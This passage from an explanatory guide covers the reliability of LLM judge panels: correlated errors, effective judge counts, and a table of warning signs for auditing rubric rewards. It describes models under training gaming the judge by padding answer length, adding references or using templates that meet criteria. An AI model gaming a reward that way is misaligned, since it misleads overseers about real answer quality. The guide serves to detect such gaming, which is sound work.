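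$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, so its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

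Choosing more varied judges may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Judges still shared errors across different model families and prompt styles.

If every judge on a panel finds answers with citations more convincing, they can all pass answer B. Roy and colleagues found no reliable link between agreement and resistance to attack. The rubrics with the lowest agreement had the lowest fool rate, while those with the second-highest agreement had the highest.

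Disagreement among judges still helps in choosing which answers people should check. But a designer who checks only disputed answers will miss errors that all the judges share, so the sample should also include answers that every judge passed. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding disputed answers from training can remove cases in which one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the others missed.

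### Signs that call for a new audit

The designer should record the error rates, average answer length and number of references per answer at the first audit, then track them on a fixed set of questions.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| References per answer rise, but checked accuracy doesn't | The score rewards the presence of references | Whether the new references exist and support their claims |
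| Answers get longer, but checked accuracy doesn't improve | The score rewards extra material | The same answers with the additions removed |
| The training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's score falls | The model is exploiting the training judge | The criteria on which the judges newly disagree |
| The same headings or phrases appear in answers to unrelated questions | A template meets general criteria | Whether a template without real content passes |
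| The corrected pass rate is well above 100% or below zero | The error rates are out of date | A new labelled sample |
| Someone changes the judge, its instructions or its search tools | The old error rates may no longer apply | The original labelled sample, graded again |

Length is the easiest of these to monitor. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, 97% of the model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. In a run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815. The HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314, so most of the extra text had not been improving the score.

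Longer answers and more references can also be real improvements, for example when a system gains access to search. If people check a new random sample and find that accuracy has risen too, the designer can keep the rubric and record the new figures as the baseline. If accuracy hasn't risen, the developer should pause tuning until the designer finds which criteria the extra text or references satisfy.
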